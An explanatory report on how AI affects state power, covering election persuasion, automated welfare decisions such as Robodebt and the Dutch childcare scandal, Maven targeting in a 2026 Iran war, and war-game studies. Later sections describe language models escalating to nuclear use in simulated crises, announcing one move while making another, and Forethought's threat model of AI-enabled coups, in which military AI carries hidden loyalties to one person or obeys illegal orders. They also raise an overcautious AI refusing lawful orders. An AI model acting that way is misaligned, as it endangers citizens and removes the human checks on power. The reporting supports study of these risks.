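Incumbents can use the same tools. In Wisconsin, the Republican congressman Derrick Van Orden posted a series of AI videos attacking his challenger, Rebecca Cooke. Truthout's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Midterm Ads* reports that she sent him a legal demand to stop, but state law on deepfakes exempts federal candidates, and he kept posting them. AI makes videos cheaper to produce, but it doesn't lower the price of the airtime campaigns buy to reach an audience.

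The best reason to expect small effects is that rival campaigns cancel out. If opposing campaigns use equally persuasive chatbots to talk to two million similar voters each, they should win over about the same number. Neither American party seems to have a lasting monopoly on AI persuasion. Republicans bought most of the AI adverts in 2026, but Schneier on Security describes a large investment gap in the Democrats' favour. One progressive fund had invested $50 million in campaign technology since 2017, while a Republican counterpart had announced a single investment of $50,000 since 2022.

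Even if opposing campaigns' effects on the vote cancel out, voters may end up knowing less. If two campaigns each mislead a million people, the result may stay the same, but two million people may be wrong about the candidates. Ridout warns that candidates may also have to spend more time answering false claims and less explaining their plans. Schroeder and colleagues argue that honest personas wouldn't reliably offset malicious ones, because social media often rewards outrage and honest campaigners won't impersonate people.

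### When the government has an advantage

These limits depend on fairly equal competition. The table shows what happens to each one if only the government has the best persuasion tools, and what happens if it can also censor replies.

| Why AI might change few votes | Only the government has the best tools | The government can also censor replies |
|---|---|---|
| Voters ignore most messages | Still limits the effect, unless people depend on a government app | Still limits the effect, but people hear fewer other views |
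| Rival campaigns cancel out | Fails if the government's advantage is large | Fails, even if the opposition has equally good tools |
| Partisanship is stable | Holds in the short run | May weaken over years as opposition parties lose touch with their supporters |
| AI helps poor challengers | They gain something but may fall further behind | Fails, because few people see what they make |

An opposition party could run its own persuasive model, so the government's advantage is more likely to come from reaching more voters. Suppose 14 million Tarvians vote, and both sides' chatbots change 2 votes in every 100 conversations. The government talks to 8 million voters through its app and gains 160,000 votes from the opposition, which talks to 1 million and gains 20,000 from the government. The net gain of 140,000 switchers widens the government's lead by 280,000 votes, or 2 percentage points. If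 two-thirds of the switchers change back before polling day, the advantage is still about 0.7 points, enough to decide a close election.

AI can also affect elections through censorship, which doesn't require persuading anyone. Schneier on Security argues that the most ominous sign for American elections is the Trump administration's use of AI to monitor and punish political speech, rather than deepfakes. People who fear punishment may stop challenging the government's claims, even if nobody deletes their posts.

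The American government also has data and money that challengers lack. It spent $3.5 million on adverts praising the Trump administration, according to the Wesleyan Media Project, though this was far less than the roughly $500 million that the two sides spent on Senate adverts in September. *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that the government also ran the records of tens of millions of voters through a federal data tool called SAVE, which checked whether people were eligible to vote and was not used for persuasion. The judge's ruling against the system shows that an American court could still object to how an incumbent used such data, which Tarvia's courts might not dare to do.

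A government could present censorship as a defence against fake supporters. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for coordinated accounts but acknowledge that real grassroots movements also produce sudden bursts of similar posts. They warn that a government could suppress dissent or promote incumbents with tools meant to counter manipulation. If the government ran the detector, it could remove a genuine protest movement by labelling it a swarm of fake accounts, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had made a mistake.

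## What happens when governments automate benefits and public services?

Automation can make public services faster and fairer, but when the rule behind it is wrong, a government repeats the same mistake in every case. In Australia and the Netherlands, such mistakes together harmed hundreds of thousands of people and lasted for years, even though both countries had independent courts and a free press. Governments announced much larger plans in 2025 and 2026, but most have not yet been carried out.

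### Four degrees of delegation

A government can hand over more or less of a decision. The table shows four degrees, using a claim for housing benefit.

| Degree | What the system does | What happens if the official does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Collects the claimant's records and points out a mismatch in her income | The claim waits |
| Recommends | Proposes a refusal and gives a reason | The claim waits |
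| Decides subject to a veto | Refuses the claim after two days unless an official objects | The refusal takes effect |
| Decides alone | Refuses the claim and sends the letter | The refusal takes effect, and only an appeal can change it |

Under the first two degrees, a tired or absent official causes a delay. Under the last two, she lets a refusal through.

Courts already use the first two, according to Savage Minds' *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here*. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court uses a program called Victor to help classify incoming cases. In China's "smart courts", judges receive an automated analysis of the file, similar past rulings and a recommended outcome.

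In Estonia, parents often receive some family benefits without applying. Few people would object to a system that decides alone if it can only approve benefits. A mistaken payment costs the treasury some money, but a family that is wrongly refused may lose its home.

### How a busy office turns a recommendation into a decision

Suppose a benefits official works seven hours a day and has 300 claims to finish. Software recommends an answer to each one. Accepting the recommendation takes her one minute, but rejecting it takes 20 because she has to read the file and write down her reasons.

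Accepting everything would take 300 of her 420 minutes. Each rejection takes an extra 19 minutes, so the remaining 120 give her time for only six. If the software is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, she will approve at least 9 of the day's 15 mistakes, even if she spots every one at a glance.

Her office can then report that officials agree with the software 98 per cent of the time. The figure would have been just as high with much worse software, because she could not have rejected more than six recommendations a day. Managers may still take it as proof that the software is accurate and let it decide alone.

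Officials may also stop looking for mistakes. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) that even legally required human oversight can be ineffective because of a lack of resources or automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too readily. Disagreeing is also personally risky, because an official who overrules the software and turns out to be wrong is solely responsible for the mistake.

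With 20 claims a day, she could read every file. But the ministry probably bought the software so it could employ fewer people, and it would save little if each of them still read every file.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was the nickname of an Australian scheme for reclaiming welfare payments, which ran from 2015 to 2019. It used automated income averaging and did not involve modern AI.

Australians on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and their payment depended on what they had earned in that fortnight. The tax office had separate records from employers, which often gave only a yearly total. The scheme's software spread this total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

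Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no earnings while on benefits. She earned A$26,000 over the year, which averages A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. The calculation makes it look as though she hid A$1,000 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits, so she gets a demand for money she doesn't owe.

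Averaging works for people who earn the same amount all year, but people who claim benefits for part of the year are especially unlikely to have steady earnings.

Before Robodebt, officials usually checked a mismatch themselves, for instance by asking the employer. Under the scheme, recipients had to find the evidence, sometimes payslips from several years earlier. If they didn't reply or couldn't find the payslips, the department relied on the average. In effect, the decision stood unless the person accused of owing money could show it was wrong.

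Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation, write that the scheme pursued 433,000 people for A$1.7 billion. The Federal Court gave similar figures when it approved a settlement with the victims in 2021, and added that the government had collected about A$751 million. Mothers testified that their sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

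The government had plenty of warning. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an official inquiry that reported in 2023, found that government lawyers had questioned whether averaging was legal in 2014, before the scheme began. In 2017, recipients told their stories online and in the press, and Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that an average could not prove a debt.

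The department could have put the question before a higher authority by appealing against Carney's decisions, but it accepted its losses in those cases and kept sending demands to everyone else. Some recipients did challenge the notices and win, contrary to Ramos and Stojmenova Duh's claim that they had no way to do so, but each win cancelled only one person's debt.

The scheme ended after legal aid lawyers took individual cases to the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averages alone and conceded that it had no valid basis for the debt of one of their clients, Deanna Amato. The Royal Commission later called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

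### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch case did involve a system that learned from data, but a harsh rule caused much of the damage.

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim an allowance towards childcare costs. From 2013, the tax authority used a model to score applications by their risk of error or fraud. The score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores and decided what to do next. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reports that these officials received no explanation of why an application's score was high.

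The consequences were often ruinous. The tax authority treated small faults in the paperwork as grounds for reclaiming a whole year's allowance. In a hypothetical case, a family that received €12,000 but couldn't prove it had paid its own €300 share of its childcare bill would have had to repay the full amount. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the childminding agency those parents used.

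Ramos and Stojmenova Duh put the number of wrongly accused families at roughly 35,000 and say that more than 2,000 of their children went into state care. Some of these children might have gone into care anyway, so the second figure doesn't measure the harm the tax authority caused. The wrongful demands began in the 2000s, before the tax authority had its self-learning model, but Ramos and Stojmenova Duh blame the model for all the accusations and date them to 2021, the year the government resigned.

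The lawyer Eva González Pérez took up the case of a group of parents in 2014. In 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority's treatment of them and called for compensation. The tax authority's legal adviser reached a similar conclusion that year, but her managers disregarded her advice. From 2018, reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL published documents and interviews that two persistent members of parliament used to question ministers.

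The courts were part of the problem, because the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed ministers, civil servants, parliament itself and the judges. Mark Rutte's government resigned the following month, more than six years after González Pérez took up the case.

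### Why correction took so long

Insiders noticed both errors early, but their superiors carried on. Appeals did not stop them either, because the Australian department treated each defeat as an exception and the Dutch courts accepted the rule. The errors became a political problem only when lawyers, reporters and members of parliament connected hundreds of separate cases.

Both cases support the fragility argument. Automating a bad rule did great harm even in healthy democracies, and people outside the ministry had to force it to stop. A government that had silenced or bought off those people might have continued for much longer. This is hard to check against real cases, though, because a country without a free press can hide similar failures.

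Ramos and Stojmenova Duh name three main risks of automated decisions: they affect many people at once, nobody can see how the system reached them, and citizens have to prove their innocence. The first and third fit Robodebt well. The second doesn't, because although the department concealed legal doubts about the formula, anyone with a calculator could have checked the formula itself.

A complicated system would add the second risk. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh give the example of Arkansas, where an algorithm replaced nurses in deciding how much home care disabled people should get. Even its creators could not fully explain how it worked. In Arkansas and in Idaho, which did something similar, people with conditions such as cerebral palsy lost 20 to 50 per cent of their care overnight. Courts eventually halted both systems.

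### The case for automation

People make arbitrary decisions too. *Refugee Roulette* (2007) compared American immigration judges who handled similar cases, and found that one judge in Miami granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants while another granted it to 88 per cent. Software that applied a single rule would at least treat similar applicants alike. An auditor could also test it with a thousand invented applications, which would be impractical with a judge.

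Speed also matters. The British government handles around a billion small transactions a year, such as passport renewals and tax returns, according to an estimate that Wuttke and colleagues cite. Many of them follow standard rules. For someone who has just lost a job, waiting six weeks for a correct decision may do more harm than a small mistake that an official can fix the next day.

One of the best measurements of success comes from India. In *Building State Capacity*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016) studied a new way of paying pensions and wages from a public jobs programme in Andhra Pradesh. Under the old system, intermediaries could delay payments or steal some of the money. The state introduced cards that let recipients prove their identity with a fingerprint, and the researchers randomised the order in which 157 subdistricts, with 19 million people, received them.

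Wages from the jobs programme arrived faster and more predictably in the subdistricts that got the cards first, and less of the money went missing. The time workers saved was worth as much as the new system cost. There was no sign that eligible people lost access. The cards automated identity checks and payments, but people still decided who deserved help. This is good evidence for automating simple tasks, but not much evidence about AI agents that assess claims.

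The same researchers found a worse result in another Indian state, Jharkhand, which made digital identity checks compulsory for collecting subsidised food. The checks didn't reduce theft on average, and some people who hadn't linked their identity number to their ration card lost their rations. Andhra Pradesh, by contrast, had continued to pay people without cards, which seems to have protected those the new system would otherwise have excluded.

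Uniform mistakes may also be easier to repair. Once the Australian government had accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could search its records for debts that depended on averaging and refund most people without making them apply. The Dutch government has had to spend years going through families' cases one at a time, because officials had made different decisions for different reasons.

### The United Arab Emirates

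On 23 April 2026, the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced that AI agents would deliver half of government services within two years. Agents are AI systems that carry out a series of actions, such as checking a permit application, requesting a missing document and issuing the permit. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the prime minister, wrote that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time", according to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026).

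Other official statements are more modest than this one, which seems to describe a system that decides alone. Mondal's *UAE to deploy agentic AI across 50% of government sectors* quotes a longer version, in which Sheikh Mohammed said that AI models can already act "without human intervention" but that the government would use AI to support decisions. In August, an official summed up the approach as "Human leads, AI enables", according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026).

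The target is much easier to reach if it counts services where AI only assists. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of a finance company in the UAE, says in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that 50 per cent is achievable on that basis, but he thinks trust and accountability still limit full autonomy in complex areas. A ministry could therefore meet the target with systems that only inform or recommend.

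So far the UAE government has mostly been preparing. It showed early AI agents for public services to more than 400 ministers and senior officials at a retreat, according to The Media Line's *UAE Moves To Put AI Agents at the Center of Government*. In August, over 100 federal officials attended a workshop on using AI in strategy and policy. Gokulan (2026) reports in *UAE's next AI leap* that the cabinet approved a full strategy only in late November, seven months after the announcement. At the same time it endorsed FedAI, a shared platform where ministries can get AI models and exchange software. Sharing cuts costs, but it could also spread one fault to many ministries.

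Two days later, the government named the first 17 companies and other partners to join FedAI. Mira, an AI assistant for government services, is due in March 2027. None of these announcements shows how many decisions AI agents make today.

The strategy's targets include training 80,000 federal employees, halving the time government operations take and improving the "quality and accuracy" of the government's work by 90 per cent. The last target is hard to interpret, because an office that gets 80 per cent of its decisions right can't become 90 per cent more accurate, though it could make 90 per cent fewer mistakes. None of the targets Gokulan lists concerns appeals or people who wrongly lose a service.

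Ramos and Stojmenova Duh call the UAE's plan reckless, partly because the government will judge ministries by how fast they adopt AI. They don't mention that Sheikh Mohammed also listed "quality of implementation" as a criterion. But a minister can count new AI agents quickly, while finding out how many people the agents have wrongly refused takes audits and appeals. The UAE also has no political parties and little independent journalism, so it largely lacks the kind of outsiders who stopped Robodebt.

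### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to Diella, software that began as a chatbot on the government's website for public services. Rama presented it as an incorruptible overseer of public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services.

A year later, Diella's role in procurement was still unclear. The head of the procurement agency said the project was in development and its technical specifications were barely finished, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). Diella has no staff or budget of its own, and the government has never named a person who is legally responsible for its decisions. The opposition has taken this question to the Constitutional Court.

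In practice, Diella mainly helps citizens with paperwork. The government counts over 3 million interactions and more than 160,000 documents issued, according to 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026). These figures measure how much people use it, but not whether it gives them the right documents.

On 17 November 2026, Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, which will also work on procurement, according to Kokonozi (2026) in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*. According to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, the new model will use AI to analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella will keep a virtual file on each business so that bidders no longer have to collect their own paperwork. In an undated notice, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the Media and Information Agency said the economy minister aimed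 to bring AI into procurement by the following autumn.

Albania has a good reason to try this, since the European Commission regularly criticises corruption in its procurement. But software can't make the people who run it honest. Prosecutors are investigating claims that officials at AKSHI, the agency that developed and manages Diella, rigged tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. They have charged the agency's director. By early September no court had convicted anyone, and the suspect contracts did not include Diella's development, according to 24 ore's *OCCRP* (2026).

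The case shows how centralisation can extend the reach of corruption. A dishonest procurement officer can rig the tenders he handles, but if one system scores every bid in the country, a dishonest administrator of that system could rig them all, and each result would appear to come from a neutral machine.

As a safeguard against this, Rama promises in Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* that losing bidders will be able to check every page of the process by hand. This could work well if the pages include the scores and the reasons for them, and if a court can cancel the result.

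### The United States

The American government has cut staff first and promised automation afterwards. The General Services Administration manages buildings and purchasing for other federal agencies. According to Savage Minds, it lost nearly 40 per cent of its staff between October 2024 and April 2026, when it announced plans to automate a million hours of work a year.

A million hours is a year's work for about 480 full-time employees, at 2,080 hours each. The GSA had roughly 12,000 employees before the cuts and has lost nearly 5,000. Even if the plan succeeds completely, automation will replace only about a tenth of the lost working time. The remaining staff will have to do the rest, or it will go undone. Like the official with 300 claims, they may then have too little time to question what the software recommends.

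This announcement is about one agency's internal work and doesn't show that AI now decides who gets federal benefits. Savage Minds adds that staff from the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting initiative once led by Elon Musk, are still speeding up automation in several agencies.

### What the public thinks

Wuttke and colleagues tested how people in Britain react to such plans. They recruited 1,201 people online, chosen to resemble the population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each person read three short descriptions of government work, on taxes, welfare benefits and the risk assessments used in bail decisions. For each one, chance determined which of five versions they saw:

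1. Human officials do the work.
2. AI does routine parts of it, with benefits such as greater efficiency.
3. AI brings the same benefits, but the government becomes dependent on it and loses human expertise.
4. AI brings the same benefits, but people can't fully challenge its decisions.
5. AI brings the same benefits, but nobody can see clearly how it reaches its decisions.

People who read only about the advantages of automation trusted the government somewhat more than those who read about human officials, with an average score of 3.71 against 3.21. But their sense that the country was losing control over important decisions also rose, from 4.14 to about 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7.

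The warnings had a much larger effect. Each raised the sense of lost control to about 5.4, and trust fell below its level for human officials. The share of people who felt a loss of control rose from 45 per cent with human officials to 82 per cent with the warning about dependence. About two-thirds or more of the people who read each of the three warnings wanted the government to use less AI.

Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success", because early gains may encourage a government to automate more until the public notices what it has lost. The experiment shows only part of that process, since participants did not live with an automated service and were not surveyed again a year later. The comparison is also a little unfair to AI, because no version warned people that human officials can be slow, biased or impossible to reach by phone. Such a warning would probably have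 reduced trust as well.

The results suggest that Tarvians might have objected to losing their caseworkers if somebody had told them about the risk.

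## What changes when militaries rely on AI to advise and decide?

Officers who approve targets that an AI system has found can run out of time to check them, like the benefits official with 300 claims, but no appeal can undo a mistaken strike. The United States used AI to help hit about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its 2026 war with Iran. People still approved the strikes, but it is much less clear how carefully they checked them.

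### From sensor to strike

The US military's main AI system for targeting is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to have AI analyse drone video, and the data company Palantir now builds most of it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from an American think tank, describes how an operator can go from raw data to an attack on one screen:

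1. Maven combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. The US command for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources in 2024.
2. Image-recognition models look for possible targets, such as vehicles, and draw a yellow box around each one.
3. The operator selects a target. The software then proposes aircraft or other weapons and ranks them, using factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
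4. The operator orders the strike and watches the result through the same sensors.

Maven also includes large language models, so far Anthropic's Claude. Staff can ask them questions in ordinary English, and the models can suggest plans or look for patterns in thousands of earlier detections.

Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary who approved Maven, distinguished "autonomy at rest", meaning software that finds targets and matches them with weapons, from "autonomy on the move", meaning machines that pursue targets themselves. Maven is the first kind and doesn't fly the weapons. The Pentagon is working on both. One reason for the second is that jamming can cut a drone's radio link, and then no human can give it permission to fire.

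In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using the Pentagon's Maven Smart System matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven had over 100,000 users by September 2026. The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). If Maven stopped working, a team of 20 could not do by hand what 2,000 people used to do. The army would need a fallback, but it has good financial reasons not to keep one.

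### Did Maven produce 5,000 targets a day?

Savage Minds reports that targeting output rose from fewer than 100 a day before Maven to more than 5,000 a day during the Iran war. It attributes the figures to an official who spoke to *Wired* and works at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government.

The figure seems to come from *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the reporter Katrina Manson. As CSIS summarises it, an unnamed official at the same agency said image recognition had made targeting ten times faster and language models made it another five times faster. Together, these gains would turn 100 targets a day into 5,000. But the book was out by early April, less than six weeks after the war began, so the official was almost certainly describing what the system could do rather than what it did in Iran.

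In the war, US forces struck far fewer than 5,000 targets a day. They struck over 1,000 in the first 24 hours. After three weeks the rate had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to a CSIS estimate in Al-Monitor (2026). Breaking Defense reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 342 a day.

CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* says that the forces were working through a target list that the command had kept for years, so even the first day's total doesn't show that AI found 1,000 targets in a day. The pace then eased, probably because the long-range missiles were scarce and cost about $3.5 million each. A shortage of missiles limits how much an air force gains from finding targets faster.

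"Target" can also mean an object the software detected, a location an officer approved or something a missile hit. In 2022, a US army corps used Maven to pass up to 267 "points of interest" a day to Ukraine as suggestions, and Ukraine decided what to attack. The figure of 13,000 for Iran counts targets struck. It isn't the number of strikes or bombs, because several strikes can hit one target and one strike can use several bombs. Airwars, a group that investigates civilian casualties, points out that militaries have no common standard for reporting any of these figures.

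### How much checking can a person do?

American officials often promise that there will always be a human in the loop. But in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson pointed out that Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which could mean only supervision. When she studied Maven in 2023 and 2024, its developers counted six points where people took part in the decision cycle. Computers were replacing people at three of these points and leaving them as supervisors at a fourth. A commander still made the final decision to strike.

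One officer told Manson how he approved an AI system's detections: "Accept. Accept. Accept." In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) argues that approving detections this way narrows the gap between AI-assisted and fully automated targeting.

The table illustrates how the time available for each check falls as the number of targets rises. It does not estimate what happened in Iran. It assumes that 20 reviewers each spend 12 hours a day checking targets, that each target gets one reviewer, and that a single commander then spends 12 hours approving them all.

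| Targets a day | Reviewer's time per target | Commander's time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8,640 seconds (2 hours 24 minutes) | 432 seconds |
| 342, the average in Iran | about 2,530 seconds (42 minutes) | about 126 seconds |
| 1,000 | 864 seconds (14 minutes) | about 43 seconds |
| 5,000 | about 173 seconds (3 minutes) | about 9 seconds |

Forty-two minutes may be plenty to check a radar station that hasn't moved for ten years, but nine seconds is too short. A real campaign can use more reviewers and several commanders, and staff can check fixed targets months before a war.

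But early checks go out of date. On the first day of the war, a strike on a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab killed over 170 people, mostly students. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites *New York Times* reporting in which officials said an American investigation had found the United States responsible. Al-Monitor reports that the building was once part of a military complex. It is unclear whether AI played any part in choosing the target. Still, a reviewer who sees only a building and a recommended weapon won't catch this kind of mistake unless she has time to ask who uses the building now.

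AI could also give people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software gathered the data and the number of targets stayed the same, analysts would have more time for each target. Maven also labels its data, so investigators could later trace what an operator saw. People also make terrible mistakes without AI, as in 2021, when an American drone strike that did not involve Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul.

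Commanders can use the time AI saves them to attack more targets, so the number of mistaken strikes can rise even if each strike is less likely to be wrong. Suppose a team strikes 100 targets a day and 4 per cent of them are mistakes. If AI lets the team strike 1,000 targets a day and cuts the error rate to 1 per cent, mistaken strikes rise from 4 to 10 a day.

There is little evidence from real wars. The first Maven algorithms, which the military sent to Somalia in 2017, were wrong more than half the time, although one spotted a person in some bushes whom every human analyst had missed. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) analysed their early use there and found no evidence that they reduced harm to civilians. That harm increased after the algorithms were introduced, but this doesn't prove that AI caused the increase, because the number of strikes or the rules for approving them may also have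 changed.

Fast targeting can also hide a failing war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces and had effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz to most oil tankers. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what their programmers intended. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. A president who sees 13,000 targets destroyed may take longer to notice that he isn't winning.

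### Who trusts an automated adviser?

Automation bias could make even a slow review worthless. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports an experiment that tested for this bias in 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system.

People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust the system. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also depended on how difficult the task was, how confident people felt and whether they had heard that the adviser was highly competent.

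If soldiers behave the same way, a short course on AI could leave them trusting it too much. The participants were members of the public, though, and trained officers might do better, or they might do worse because in a war they are tired and short of time, and could have to explain to a superior why they overruled the system.

### Language models in simulated crises

AI can also advise on whether to fight at all. Researchers can't test this in a real crisis, so they have language models play through invented ones.

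In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five language models in simulations where AI agents controlled eight invented countries. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old, and the scenarios were simple. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts.

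Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, then ran a more elaborate tournament with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games in all. The models acted as the leaders of two nuclear powers in crises over matters such as alliances, resources or regime survival.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it would do, and then chose its actual move. The announcement could be a lie, and both sides moved at once. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

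The table shows how often each model reached four levels of escalation. Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of its game against itself, so a single game can change a figure by 7 percentage points.

| Model | Nuclear threats or alerts | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of all-out nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
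| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In 95 per cent of the games both sides made nuclear threats or went on alert, which is not the same as using the weapons. Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for the battlefield rather than for destroying the enemy's cities. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated the slightly less extreme option it had chosen. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

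No model picked any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing. The most conciliatory move any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of actions. Opponents reduced their aggression after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks.

The effect of deadlines may be the most worrying result for a government that wants to test an AI adviser. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost every game against another model, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17 per cent of cases. With a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 per cent of its games against other models. Officials who had tested it only without a deadline would have thought it safe, perhaps too timid. Payne notes that the deadlines varied by scenario, so differences between the scenarios may explain part of the change.

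### Why a game may not predict a real crisis

A model may play a war game to win because nobody dies in one. Payne's instructions also encouraged boldness. They gave one leader a reputation for being unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and in some scenarios Payne told the models that the opportunity might not come again. The models have probably learned from novels and strategy books in which leaders behave dramatically, which may affect a role-play more than a sober briefing.

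A real government would also be unlikely to let a model decide alone. A president could ask for a second opinion, call the other side or wait a day, and generals and allies could object. The game left all these people out, and newer models might behave differently.

The results still have some value despite these differences, because real crises also have deadlines, and real advisers also have to work with false alarms and hostile rivals. The game shows that a model's restraint can depend on how someone presents the problem. We can't infer from it how often a real command would escalate, and a model that showed restraint in every game could still give reckless advice in a situation nobody had thought to simulate.

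### When soldiers can't refuse

Human armies also limit what a ruler can do at home. Officials can delay, leak or refuse, as Nagawa argues, and soldiers can refuse to shoot. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this limit:

1. Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going.
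2. Because these people can refuse, a ruler has to keep enough of them on his side.
3. AI systems that outperform people could replace them, first where rivals are doing the same.
4. Developers could train those systems to obey one person.
5. That person could then seize or keep power without much human support.

Suppose a president orders 500 soldiers to fire on a peaceful crowd, and each one independently has a 1 per cent chance of refusing. There is then a 99.3 per cent chance that at least one refuses (1 minus 0.99 to the power of 500). If the president instead sends 500 robots running the same model, and that model has a 1 per cent chance of refusing, they all make the same choice, so there is a 99 per cent chance that every robot fires. One soldier's refusal may not save the crowd, but it can encourage others to refuse and leaves a witness who may testify. Real soldiers influence one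 another, so their choices are less independent than the calculation assumes.

Forethought, a research organisation, imagines how a democracy could become vulnerable to a coup without anyone planning one. During a confrontation with a rival, the military hurriedly buys robot soldiers. The president insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the president, but never settle which comes first. The robots will therefore sometimes carry out his orders even when they are illegal and could help him stage a coup.

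He wouldn't need to replace the whole army. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the other forces from intervening. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also consider a company boss who builds secret loyalties into military AI, and a small group that keeps the most capable systems for itself.

These arguments depend on AI far more capable than today's, as the people making them acknowledge. Maven makes targeting teams smaller, but people still fly most of the aircraft, guard the bases and approve the strikes. General Chris Donahue, who expanded Maven's use in support of Ukraine, told Manson that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated". That is a supporter's prediction, and the war in Iran doesn't show that he is right.

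### Could an AI soldier refuse instead?

Developers could build military AI to refuse unlawful orders, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend. They don't expect AI to be slavishly loyal by default, because military systems will face a lot of scrutiny and there will be pressure to make them follow the law. They also want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to prevent any one person from commanding enough of it to stage a coup.

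Such an AI might be better than people at refusing to carry out a massacre. Human soldiers have carried out many, often because they feared punishment or trusted their officers. A robot has no family for the regime to threaten. If the model refused, all 500 copies would refuse together, and the president would face something close to a mutiny.

The president may be able to influence how a military AI model is trained. He could demand a version that obeys him. The Pentagon tried to cut off Anthropic after the company refused to drop limits on Claude's use, which suggests that a supplier that refuses may be punished. Someone would also have to check the finished system for hidden loyalties.

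The law can also be unclear or change. In one of Forethought's scenarios, judges under pressure from a head of state allow him to automate the government. An AI that follows the law exactly would then not obstruct him. A very cautious AI, on the other hand, might refuse a lawful order to defend the country while it waited for a legal question to be settled.

Finally, an AI can judge only the situation its data describes. A soldier at a barricade may recognise his neighbours and see that they are carrying bread. A robot that would never knowingly fire on peaceful protesters may still fire if Tarvia's surveillance system has labelled them armed rebels.

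## Why can one shared system fail everywhere at once?

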